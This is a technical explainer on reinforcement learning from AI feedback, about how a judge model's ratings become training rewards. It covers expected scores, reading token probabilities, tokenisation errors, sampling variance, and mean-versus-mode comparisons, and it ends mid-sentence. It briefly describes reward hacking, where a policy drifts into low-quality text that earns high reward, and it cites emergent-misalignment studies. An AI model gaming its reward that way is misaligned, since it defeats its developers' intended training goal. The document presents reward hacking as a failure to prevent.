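# Turning a language model's ratings into rewards: expected scores, token likelihoods and pairwise AI feedback

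## Ratings, rewards and the place of AI feedback in training

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods that train one language model using another's evaluations. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that evaluates its outputs is called the judge. In the simplest setup, the judge receives a question and the policy's answer, and gives the answer a rating on a numeric scale, such as 1 to 10. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. RLAIF is attractive mostly because human judgements of the same outputs cost more and take longer to collect.

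To be used in training, a rating must first become a reward, the number that the algorithm tries to increase. Training works by comparing outputs, often several answers to the same question, and if the judge gives every answer an 8, its ratings can't distinguish them. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found many such ties when they used OpenAI's GPT models to grade summaries and dialogue. On some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominated the grades, and the models usually printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to plan their reasoning, studies a reward that combines a judge's score with the chance that the plan executes correctly. It proves that if the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, the reward ranks the attempts exactly as execution success alone would.

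The reward needs consistency as well as fine resolution, so an 8 has to represent the same quality for every output. If the judge gives a terse answer an 8 and an equally good chatty answer a 6, training will push the policy towards terseness, whatever the prompt told the judge to look for.

### What a judge computes before it prints a digit

The printed digit leaves out most of what the judge has computed. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design as autoregressive, meaning that each prediction depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

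At every position the model's final layer produces one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the logit of token $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Suppose a judge is about to print its rating, with a logit of 2 for "8", 1 for "7" and 0 for "9", and logits low enough to ignore for all other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding, which always prints the most probable token, prints "8". If a second answer swaps the logits of "7" and "9", the judge still prints "8", but "9" now has a probability of 0.24 and "7" only 0.09. A reader can therefore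 distinguish the two answers by their probabilities but not by their printed ratings.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them does not change the probabilities. A developer can therefore apply softmax to the score tokens alone (the tokens, or short token sequences, that spell the allowed ratings) and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The result, called the rating distribution, is the same as taking the full set of probabilities, keeping those of the allowed ratings and rescaling them to sum to one.

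This approach can also use tokens other than digits. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) states the general principle that a suitable prompt, together with the probabilities a language model assigns to particular tokens, defines a scoring function, and that reinforcement learning can train a policy to produce answers that score highly under it.

### From a reward to a changed policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation, and a reward is a number that measures how desirable the action was. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a completion $y$, and the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over completions, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. As Lambert explains, this setup is simpler than textbook reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a dataset, the completion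 does not determine the next prompt, and the entire response usually receives one reward, after it is complete. A game-playing program, by contrast, may receive a reward at every move.

Policy-gradient methods sample a completion, compute a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make that completion more probable, and apply the change in proportion to the reward. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training judges by reinforcement learning, describes the reward as a scalar weight on the gradient. The derivation assumes that the reward does not depend on $\theta$, which is true when the judge's weights are frozen.

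The raw reward makes a poor weight. If all rewards are positive, every completion that the algorithm happens to sample gets a push upward, the bad ones included. The usual remedy is to weight by the advantage, which measures how much better the completion did than expected. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study that compared AI feedback with human feedback, use an algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE with a baseline. A second network, the value function $V$, predicts the final reward $R$ from the text so far, and the loss that training minimises is

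$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\,\bigl(R - V(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $a_t$ is the token that the policy wrote at step $t$ and $x_t$ is everything before it. A reward of 0.4 therefore has no fixed meaning. Where the value function predicted 0.1, the advantage is +0.3 and the tokens become more likely. Where it predicted 0.6, the advantage is −0.2 and the same reward makes them less likely.

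A common alternative drops the value function. The policy generates several completions for one prompt, and the algorithm computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known algorithm that uses this group normalisation. If a judge prints "8" for every completion in the group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

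Most recipes also restrain the policy. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer saves a copy of the model as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then charges the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability onto text that the reference model makes unlikely. The quantity to maximise becomes

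$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lee and colleagues use a variant that weights the reward by $1-\beta$ and the penalty by $\beta$. They include the penalty because without it the policy can drift into unnatural or low-quality language that earns a high reward, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter. Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping $\beta$ fixed cuts the penalty's weight relative to the reward to a tenth of what it was.

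### Reward models, and two places to put a judge

AI feedback entered this machinery as a substitute for people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between pairs of outputs, and fit a reward model to those preferences. The reward model is a separate network that reads a prompt and a completion and returns one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Its standard training loss is

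$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\bigr),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the output that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred output scores one point higher, the reward model in effect gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. A reward model's scale therefore has no natural zero, and its values have no verbal definitions. A judge's rating scale can have fixed reference points, because the prompt can define what a 1 and a 10 mean, but the judge may not apply those definitions consistently.

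Canonical RLAIF keeps the reward model but replaces the human annotator with a language model, called the judge. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the judge receives a prompt and two candidate outputs, and the developers record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the better output. These probabilities, say 0.6 and 0.4, form a soft label, and training fits the reward model to it with a cross-entropy loss. For this label, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the first output about 0.41 higher than the second, because $\sigma(0.41)$ is roughly 0.6. The judge is not used after the labelling. The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy.

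Direct-RLAIF, which the same paper introduces, trains the policy on the judge's ratings directly, without a reward model. The developers prompt the judge to score each of the policy's outputs from 1 to 10. They read the probability of each score token, renormalise these probabilities and use them to calculate the mean rating, or expected score. They then rescale the expected score to lie between −1 and 1 and pass it to the training algorithm as the reward.

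Lee and colleagues give two reasons for using a judge's scores directly as rewards, without training a reward model. Labelling pairs and training a reward model takes time, and the reward model goes stale. It typically learns from outputs that the policy produced before reinforcement learning began, and as the policy changes, its new outputs resemble those examples less and less. Retraining the reward model periodically would help but would take even more time. A judge that scores outputs directly doesn't need this retraining, though its ratings may also be poor on some text. It also takes more compute to run during training, because it must read every output the policy samples. In canonical RLAIF, the judge labels its pairs once, so a developer can use a much larger judge.

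Canonical RLAIF and direct-RLAIF differ in two ways. In canonical RLAIF, the judge compares outputs (pairwise AI feedback) and a reward model is trained on those comparisons, whereas direct-RLAIF has no reward model and the judge rates one output at a time (pointwise feedback). An experiment that compares the two schemes therefore can't show by itself which difference mattered.

### How the pieces came together

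Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF under that name in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained a reward model on a mixture of human preferences about helpfulness and AI preferences about harmlessness. Probability-weighted ratings came from separate work on the automatic evaluation of text. In a 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues proposed them as a finer-grained grade and warned that a model trained on such grades might fit the judge's criteria instead of the task's. Lee and colleagues used the weighted rating as a training reward in a paper that circulated from 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024.

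By 2025 several groups were using judges to check outputs against written rubrics and giving a reward for each criterion met. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes this method and tries to improve on it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the judge itself to write out its reasoning before it scores. They class their method as a special case of RLAIF. They argue that an ordinary reward model returns a number without any reasoning, while the rule-based checkers popular in mathematics and coding require a reference answer that is often hard to obtain or compare against.

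### Two tests of a scoring scheme

Researchers can test whether a judge's ratings work as rewards in two ways, which can give different results. One is to compare the judge with people. Lee and colleagues measure AI labeler alignment, the share of pairs on which the judge and a human annotator pick the same output, while Liu and colleagues measure the correlation between a judge's grades and human ones. The other is to train a policy on the judge's scores and have people evaluate its outputs. The usual measure is the win rate, the percentage of cases in which annotators prefer one policy's output to another's.

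Good agreement makes a good policy more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Agreement tests use a fixed collection of outputs, and training soon leads the policy to produce outputs outside that collection. A judge can also have a respectable overall correlation because it separates strong answers on one prompt from weak answers on another, while barely distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. Group normalisation uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues similarly say that a reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences is correlated with its usefulness but may not reflect how well it works in training. They say the real assessment is to run the training and have human evaluators assess the final policy.

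### Where the design choices arise

Between the judge's prompt and the updated policy, a developer has to settle five things.

1. What to ask. The prompt can request a rating, a comparison or a plain verdict. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) casts the judge as a mathematics teacher and asks whether a solution is correct, yes or no. The prompt can also request a rationale, which is reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict.

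2. What to read. In the rubric arrangement that *Grad2Reward* describes, the judge emits "True" or "False", and the output earns the criterion's full weight or nothing. The knowledge-distillation paper reads the logits of "Yes" and "No" instead, which preserves the difference between a confident yes and a marginal one.

3. What number to compute. A rating distribution has a mean and a most likely value, and these need not agree. A yes-or-no verdict can supply a probability or the logarithm of one.

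4. How to rescale it. A score between 1 and 10 can go into training as it stands, or the developer can map it to a fixed range, centre it or stretch it.

5. How to update the policy. This covers the choice of algorithm and baseline, the strength of the KL penalty and whether the judge scores outputs during training or only labels data beforehand.

The effect of rescaling ratings depends on the training method. Mapping 1–10 onto −1 to 1, for example, does not change the advantages under group normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such linear change. With a learned value function and a KL penalty, the same mapping shrinks differences between ratings to two-ninths of their size, which makes the penalty 4.5 times as strong relative to the reward.

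## From a rating prompt to an expected score

Direct-RLAIF computes the reward for an output from the judge model's token probabilities at the point where the rating is about to appear. To get an expected score, a developer defines a rating scale in the prompt, obtains the probability of each allowed rating, and averages the ratings weighted by those probabilities. Obtaining the probabilities is the hardest part because ratings and tokens do not always match one-to-one, and many commercial models do not return probabilities.

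### The prompt and its scale

Lee and colleagues begin their prompt for rating summaries with "You are an expert summary rater". They then ask for "a SCORE from 1 to 10 that rates the quality of the SUMMARY" given the original text, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". The Reddit post follows, then the summary under the label "SUMMARY:", and finally the word "SCORE:". In their prompt for helpful dialogue, 1 means a "useless and dishonest" response and 10 means a "perfectly helpful and honest" one. This puts helpfulness and honesty on one scale without specifying how to score a response that is helpful but dishonest.

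The prompt ends with "SCORE:" because a number is the most natural continuation, so most of the judge's next-token probability falls on ratings. Without that ending, the judge might begin with "This summary", and the probabilities for its first token would contain almost no information about the rating.

Both prompts define only the ends of the scale. In *G-EVAL*, Liu and colleagues use a longer prompt that introduces the task, defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and lists evaluation steps. A language model writes these steps from the introduction and the definition before it sees any article, so the same steps apply to every summary. The prompt ends with a form to fill in, "Coherence:". *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a G-Eval prompt with a scale of 0 to 4 and a sentence describing each level, from an answer unrelated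 to a reference text up to one that matches it fully. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) lists qualities for the judge to consider, such as accuracy and depth, and asks for an integer from 1 to 9 without describing any level.

### The calculation

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge's next text is the rating $i$. Some probability usually falls on text that is not a rating, so the ten values of $p_i$ sum to less than one. Dividing each by their total gives the rating distribution, and the expected score is its mean:

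$$P(i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i).$$

Suppose a judge reads response A and gives a probability of 0.08 to "6", 0.28 to "7", 0.32 to "8" and 0.12 to "9". The remaining 0.20 goes to line breaks and to words that might open a sentence. The four ratings total 0.80, and dividing by that figure gives 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15. The expected score is then

$$6(0.10) + 7(0.35) + 8(0.40) + 9(0.15) = 7.60.$$

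The table sets A beside a second response, B, after the same division.

| Response | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Printed rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 8 | 7.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.25 |

The judge prints an 8 for both responses, but A's expected score is 0.35 higher because the judge gave B a higher probability of a 6 and a lower probability of a 9.

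Liu and colleagues introduced the weighted sum because one digit often dominated the ratings and many texts received the same score. They suspected that the dominant digit also lowered the correlation with human judgement. In their example, a summary of a news story gets 2.59 for coherence, a score that a judge limited to whole numbers could not give.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Weighting the scores by their probabilities raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings, which measures agreement in rank order, from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. But for GPT-4, Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that the judge and the humans order the same way with the number they order oppositely. Liu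 and colleagues attribute the fall to ties. A tied pair counts neither for nor against the judge, so a judge that ties two close summaries avoids the penalty for putting them in the wrong order. This explanation is plausible, but even GPT-4's Spearman correlation rose only slightly.

### When the judge returns only text

A developer who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits, but the user of a hosted model gets only what the provider's interface returns, usually the logarithms of a few probabilities. A value of −0.92, for example, means a probability of about 0.40. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that requesting all 20 works with GPT-4.1 nano.

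Token probabilities are harder to get from reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of reasoning before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the supported request parameters differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error to expect across the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reports a similar error from Gemini 2.0 Flash in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and the reply confirms that Gemini did not yet support the feature through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. That reply does not cover Gemini's own interface, and the model is now several generations old. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and providers change these settings without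 much notice, so it is safer to send a test request before designing a reward around token probabilities.

The substitute is to sample. If the judge draws a rating $X$ at random from its rating distribution, the average value of $X$ over many draws is $\sum_i i\,P(i)$, which is the expected score. One sampled rating is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. It is also a noisy one, with variance

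$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i P(i)\,(i-s)^2.$$

The ratings have a variance of 0.74 for response A and 0.79 for response B, so a single rating typically differs from its expected score by almost a point, while the two expected scores differ by only 0.35. If the judge rates each response once, A scores higher 45% of the time, B scores higher 25% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time.

Averaging helps because the variances of independent draws add. The sum of $n$ ratings has variance $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves

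$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 20 ratings of each response, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.28, and B still scores higher about 9% of the time. About 50 ratings of each would make the gap twice its standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings.

Liu and colleagues used 20 samples for GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time, and *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* uses the same number. Both sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues also set top_p to 1. This setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, and a value of 1 keeps them all. A lower temperature or top_p changes the distribution, so more samples only bring the average closer to the wrong mean. The user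 who quoted the GPT-5 error also reports that some OpenAI models had accepted only a top_p of 0.98. That value would remove only rare ratings, but a developer can't change it.

Sampling takes more compute during training than during evaluation. Lee and colleagues train in batches of 128, so estimating each reward from 20 samples would require 2,560 ratings per batch.

### Ratings that follow a rationale

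If the judge writes a rationale before its rating, the rating depends on which rationale it happened to write. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions with GPT-4o, writes this out. With $R_j$ as one possible rationale,

$$P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid R_j)\,P(R_j), \qquad s = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\mathbb{E}(i \mid R)\bigr].$$

A developer who lets the judge write one rationale and then reads the score tokens gets $\mathbb{E}(i \mid R)$ for that rationale alone. This approximates $s$ well when the conditional mean varies little between rationales. *G-VEval* reports that it varied little in its experiments, but it may vary more elsewhere. Suppose half of a judge's rationales mention a factual error and lead to a mean rating of 4, while the other half omit the error and lead to a mean of 8. The overall expected score is 6, but a reading after one rationale gives 4 or 8, and the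 distribution around either value may be narrow enough to make the judge appear confident.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the rating distribution narrows when the judge writes an explanation before rating. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B rate single responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With the explanation, the average standard deviation of the distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to the explanation following one line of reasoning, which removes the uncertainty the judge had at the start. They generated each explanation by greedy decoding, so the smaller figures leave out any variation in ratings across the different explanations the judge could have written.

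The variance of a sampled rating splits along the same line:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(i \mid R)\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}_R\bigl(\mathbb{E}[i \mid R]\bigr).$$

Sampling $n$ rationales and averaging the printed ratings leaves an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the interface also returns probabilities, the developer can instead compute an expected score after each rationale and average those scores. This removes the variance from sampling a rating after each rationale, and leaves only the variance in expected scores between rationales, divided by $n$. In the example of the missed error, this would help little, because almost all of the variance comes from the rationales.

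### Errors in reading the probabilities

The formula needs the probability of a rating, while a language model supplies the probability of a token. On a scale of 1 to 10 the two can come apart at the top. Some tokenisers have a single token for "10", and others split it into "1" and "0". Suppose a judge with the second kind of tokeniser gives "9" a probability of 0.70 and "1" a probability of 0.30, and nine times out of ten it would follow the "1" with a "0". The rating 10 then has a probability of 0.27 and the rating 1 has 0.03, so the expected score is

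$$10(0.27) + 1(0.03) + 9(0.70) = 9.03.$$

A program that reads only the first token counts the whole 0.30 as a rating of 1 and returns $1(0.30) + 9(0.70) = 6.60$. The error grows as the judge puts more probability on 10. If the judge moves to 0.90 on "1" and 0.10 on "9", and the chance that "0" follows "1" stays the same, the true mean rises slightly to 9.09 but the first-token reading falls to 1.80. A policy trained on that reading would learn to avoid outputs that the judge rates 10.

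Appending each allowed rating to the prompt and computing the probability of the whole string only partly fixes the problem. It gives the correct 0.27 for "10", but the probability of "1" is still 0.30, because it includes every continuation that begins with a 1. The three probabilities now add up to 1.27, and the mean after renormalisation is 7.32. The calculation must also require the rating to end, for instance by including the probability of a line break after it. Lee and colleagues do not specify how the tokeniser of their judge, PaLM 2, handles "10".

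The repair is harder with hosted models. An interface that returns the probabilities of alternative tokens does so only at positions in the text the model actually printed. If the judge printed "9", the response includes the probability of "1" at that position but not the probability that "0" would have followed the "1". The simplest solution is a scale with no two-digit ratings, such as 1 to 9 or 0 to 4.

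Decimals cause the same trouble throughout the scale. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* that a model writes "3.8" as "3", "." and "8", and that tokenisers may differ on whether the "85" in "3.85" is one token or two. The probability of the first "3" therefore covers everything from 3.0 to 3.99, and a judge that puts all its probability on "3.8" gets a first-token score of 3. Ji and colleagues have their judge print integers from 1 to 5 and recover the fraction from the probabilities, so that 0.4 on "3" and 0.6 on "4" gives 3.6. They also train the judge so that these fractional scores match human scores.

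Many tokenisers have one token for "8" and another for "8" with a space in front, and after "SCORE:" the judge may put nearly all its probability on the version with the space. This is easy to overlook, because a program that looks up the digits without the space will still find ten small probabilities, which will look like an ordinary rating distribution after renormalisation. Where both versions of a digit have non-negligible probability, the program should add the two probabilities.

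When the judge writes other text around its rating, the program must also find the rating's position. Wang and colleagues look for the format that the prompt specifies. If it is missing, they use the last position where the allowed ratings hold more than half of the total probability, and if no position qualifies, they record the minimum rating of 1. That default may be tolerable in an evaluation, but in training it would punish the policy for the judge's formatting failure. When their open-weight judges give no rationale, they avoid the search by writing the start of the judge's reply themselves, for example "Rating A:", and reading the next token.

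Ji and colleagues' judge writes its ratings in a structured record with named fields, so locating a rating one token off would land on a comma or quotation mark. To avoid this, the researchers find each digit in the raw text, match it to its token, and read the logits one position earlier, because a language model predicts each token from the text before it. If the match is missing or ambiguous, they leave that example out of the training loss on scores.

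Some studies skip the division by the total. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. It uses GPT-4o to rate responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, then multiplies each number by its raw probability and adds the results. If the ratings hold 90% of the probability, a response that should get 80 gets 72 and one that should get 20 gets 18, so the error lowers the scores and narrows the gaps between them. Two equally good responses can also get different scores if the judge is more likely to begin one verdict with a word instead of a number, because that leaves less probability on the ratings.

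Renormalisation corrects this shrinkage, but it can't restore ratings that the interface never returned. A scale of 0 to 100 has 101 ratings, and with a limit of 20 tokens per position at least 81 of them are missing. The resulting error has a limit. Let $m$ be the missing probability, $\hat s$ the mean of the ratings that the interface did return, and $a$ and $b$ the ends of the scale. Even if all the missing probability belongs to ratings, the true mean lies between

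$$(1-m)\hat s + ma \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\hat s + mb.$$

With a visible mean of 80, that range is 78.4 to 80.4 when 2% of the probability is missing, which is harmless for most purposes, but 64 to 84 when 20% is missing. The total probability on allowed ratings is therefore worth recording for every output. A very low total often means that the judge was about to refuse or to write a sentence, and renormalisation hides this by rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

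The temperature of the softmax also changes the expected score. Dividing every logit by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax gives

$$P_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of rating $i$. A temperature below 1 concentrates the distribution on the likeliest rating. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expected scores of A and B become 7.62 and 7.33, and at $\tau = 0.25$ they become 7.64 and 7.58. As the temperature approaches zero, both approach 8 and the tie returns. A very high temperature spreads the probability evenly over the scale and pulls every score towards its midpoint, 5.5. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 1, as do Ji and colleagues during training unless they state otherwise. Two expected scores are comparable only if the developer computed them at the same temperature.

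### Equal steps and split verdicts

Even with a correct reading, taking a mean assumes that every step between neighbouring ratings is the same size, a linearity assumption that Wang and colleagues note. A prompt that defines only "awful" and "perfect" gives the judge no reason to space the ratings evenly.

Even when a rating prompt defines every level, the order of expected scores can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. On the 0-to-4 scale in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, a 2 means that the answer contains inaccuracies, a 3 that it has only minor omissions and a 4 that it is completely accurate. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 3 with probability 1, and a second answer a 2 with probability 0.45 and a 4 with probability 0.55. The second answer ranks higher, with an expected score of 3.1 against 3. A developer who cares much more about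 inaccuracies than about omissions might instead value the five levels at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6. With the same probabilities, the first answer's expected score is then 5 and the second's is 4.2, so the order reverses. Comparing the most likely ratings would put the second answer ahead under either set of values, because both sets rank the levels in the same order.

Response A, however, scores higher than B under any values that increase with the rating, because A is more likely to be rated at least 7, at least 8 and at least 9. The spacing between the values affects only the size of A's lead, but that size also matters when the score is used as a reward.

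The mean also doesn't show how spread out the distribution is. A judge that gives equal probability to 2 and 10 produces an expected score of 6, and so does a judge that is certain of a 6. The first case might arise when an answer depends on a fact the judge cannot verify, so that the answer is either nearly worthless or perfect. If the two possibilities really are equally likely, 6 is a fair average over many such answers, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the policy to avoid confident guesses, because a guess gets the same reward as a reliably mediocre answer. The variance is 16 in the first case and 0 in the second, and a developer can compute it from the same probabilities without running the judge again.

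## Expected score against the single most likely rating

The simplest way to use a rating distribution is to take the most likely rating, which is the one greedy decoding would print. The expected score takes more work to obtain, so a developer needs a reason to prefer it. To look for one, Wang and colleagues measured how often each method gives the better of two responses a higher score.

### The mean and the mode on labelled pairs

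They ran four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, which label the better response in each pair. In the pointwise experiments, a judge rated each response separately from 1 to 9. A method earned one point if the better response got the higher value and half a point for a tie, which is the average score for guessing. The table shows results on RewardBench when the judges wrote no rationale.

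| Judge | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean | Pairs with equal modal ratings | Accuracy of the mean on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Wang and colleagues also compared the mean with the mode in pairwise and listwise judging, where the judge sees two or more responses at once. Across all settings, the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, though these comparisons share judges and data and so are far from independent. Once a developer has the probabilities, using the mean instead of the mode takes essentially no extra computation.

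Ties explain nearly all of the pointwise gain. If the modal ratings tie on a share $t$ of pairs, and the mean picks the better response in a share $a$ of those, then replacing the coin toss with the mean adds

$$t\,(a - 0.5)$$

to the accuracy. For GPT-4o this is 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, out of an observed gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.35 × 0.19, or 6.7 points, out of 7.1. On pairs where the modal ratings differ, the mean therefore adds less than half a point, and both methods are right about 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are estimates from rounded figures, but the pattern is clear enough. The mean rarely overrules the mode to good effect. It mostly breaks ties, and it does so with an accuracy well above chance but well below the judge's accuracy on easier pairs.

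The benefit should therefore be largest where modal ratings tie most often. Ties are likely when the responses resemble each other, as when one policy writes several completions for the same prompt.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a separate group's study of inconsistency in judges, proves that two rating distributions can have the same mode but different means, as responses A and B did. The proof shows only that such pairs exist. Two distributions can also have the same mean but different modes. A judge that gives 7 a probability of 1 and a judge that gives 8 a probability of two-thirds and 5 a probability of one-third both have a mean of 7, but their modes are 7 and 8. Proofs of this kind can't show which number is the better guide to quality, so the case for the mean has to rest on the experiments.

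Their own experiments instead measure the conflict ratio, the share of pairs on which a judge's separate ratings disagree with its verdict when it compares the two responses directly. Switching from the printed rating to the expected score, on an unchanged 5-point scale, lowered the ratio from 29.7% to 26.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 28.0% to 25.5% for GPT-4o, but only from 24.4% to 24.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The measure favours the expected score because it counts equal ratings as a full conflict whenever the direct comparison names a winner, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi would give half a point. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge's ratings and direct comparison can agree and both be wrong.

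### More levels on the scale

A finer scale might reduce ties without using token probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this by moving from 9 levels to 99. Most summaries of the rating distribution that can only return an allowed rating, such as the median, improved. The mode improved only when the judge wrote a rationale first.

This is partly because the judges' probability on the 99-level scale clustered on multiples of 5, so the most likely rating (the mode) was usually one of about 19 values. Adding levels between 80 and 85 does little for the mode if the highest peak is always at 80 or 85. The median can still move, because it depends on how much probability lies on either side of it, including the small amounts on 82 or 83.

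Newer and stronger judges also cluster their scores on a few values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for integers from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values, and two-thirds of the pairs of similar responses received equal scores. Landesberg also estimated how much coarse scales hurt when a developer uses the scores to pick the best response to a prompt. With the noise in the scores held fixed, 100 levels captured 57.3% of the possible improvement over a random pick, compared with 54.9% for 20 levels, 51.1% for 10 and 40.8% for 5. Most of the loss comes below 10 levels, so a judge that really used 20 levels would lose little. Yes-or-no scales are the coarsest, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves sampled yes-or-no verdicts out of its main baselines because they produce so many ties.

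Finer scales can make ratings worse. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that judges agreed best with the human consensus on a 0-to-5 scale and worst on a 0-to-10 scale. *TrustJudge* reports fewer conflicts with each increase from 5 to 10 to 100 points. These results are compatible because the scale study measured absolute agreement, meaning whether a judge and a person give the same response the same number, while the conflict ratio depends on order and penalises ties. When training compares rewards only with others for the same prompt, their order and approximate spacing matter more than their absolute level. Neither study tested which scale trains the best policy.

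Token probabilities are also harder to use on a long scale. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters to score responses from 0 to 100. A check before the main run showed that the model's first token was almost always a single digit, so an expected score computed from that token would have treated a rating of 85 as 8. Every response would have fallen below the study's minimum for coherence, without the program raising an error. The study used the printed ratings instead, which were round numbers.

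A developer with access to the probabilities can avoid most of these difficulties by using the mean on a scale of 1 to 9. The mean can take any value between the ratings, so adding more levels helps little, and each rating fits in one digit.

The expected-score formula printed in *TrustJudge* is unsuitable for long scales because it applies the exponential to the probabilities when it should apply it to the logits. On a 100-level scale, this makes the distribution almost uniform and pulls every score towards the middle.

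### Other ways to summarise the distribution

The mean and the mode are two of many possible summaries, and Wang and colleagues tested several others. The median is the rating at which the cumulative probability, counted from the bottom of the scale, reaches one half. The first percentile is the rating at which it reaches 1%, so it describes roughly the worst rating that the judge considers possible. A risk-averse mean starts from the expected score and subtracts a penalty for probability that lies below it. A standard penalty is the lower semi-deviation, which gives

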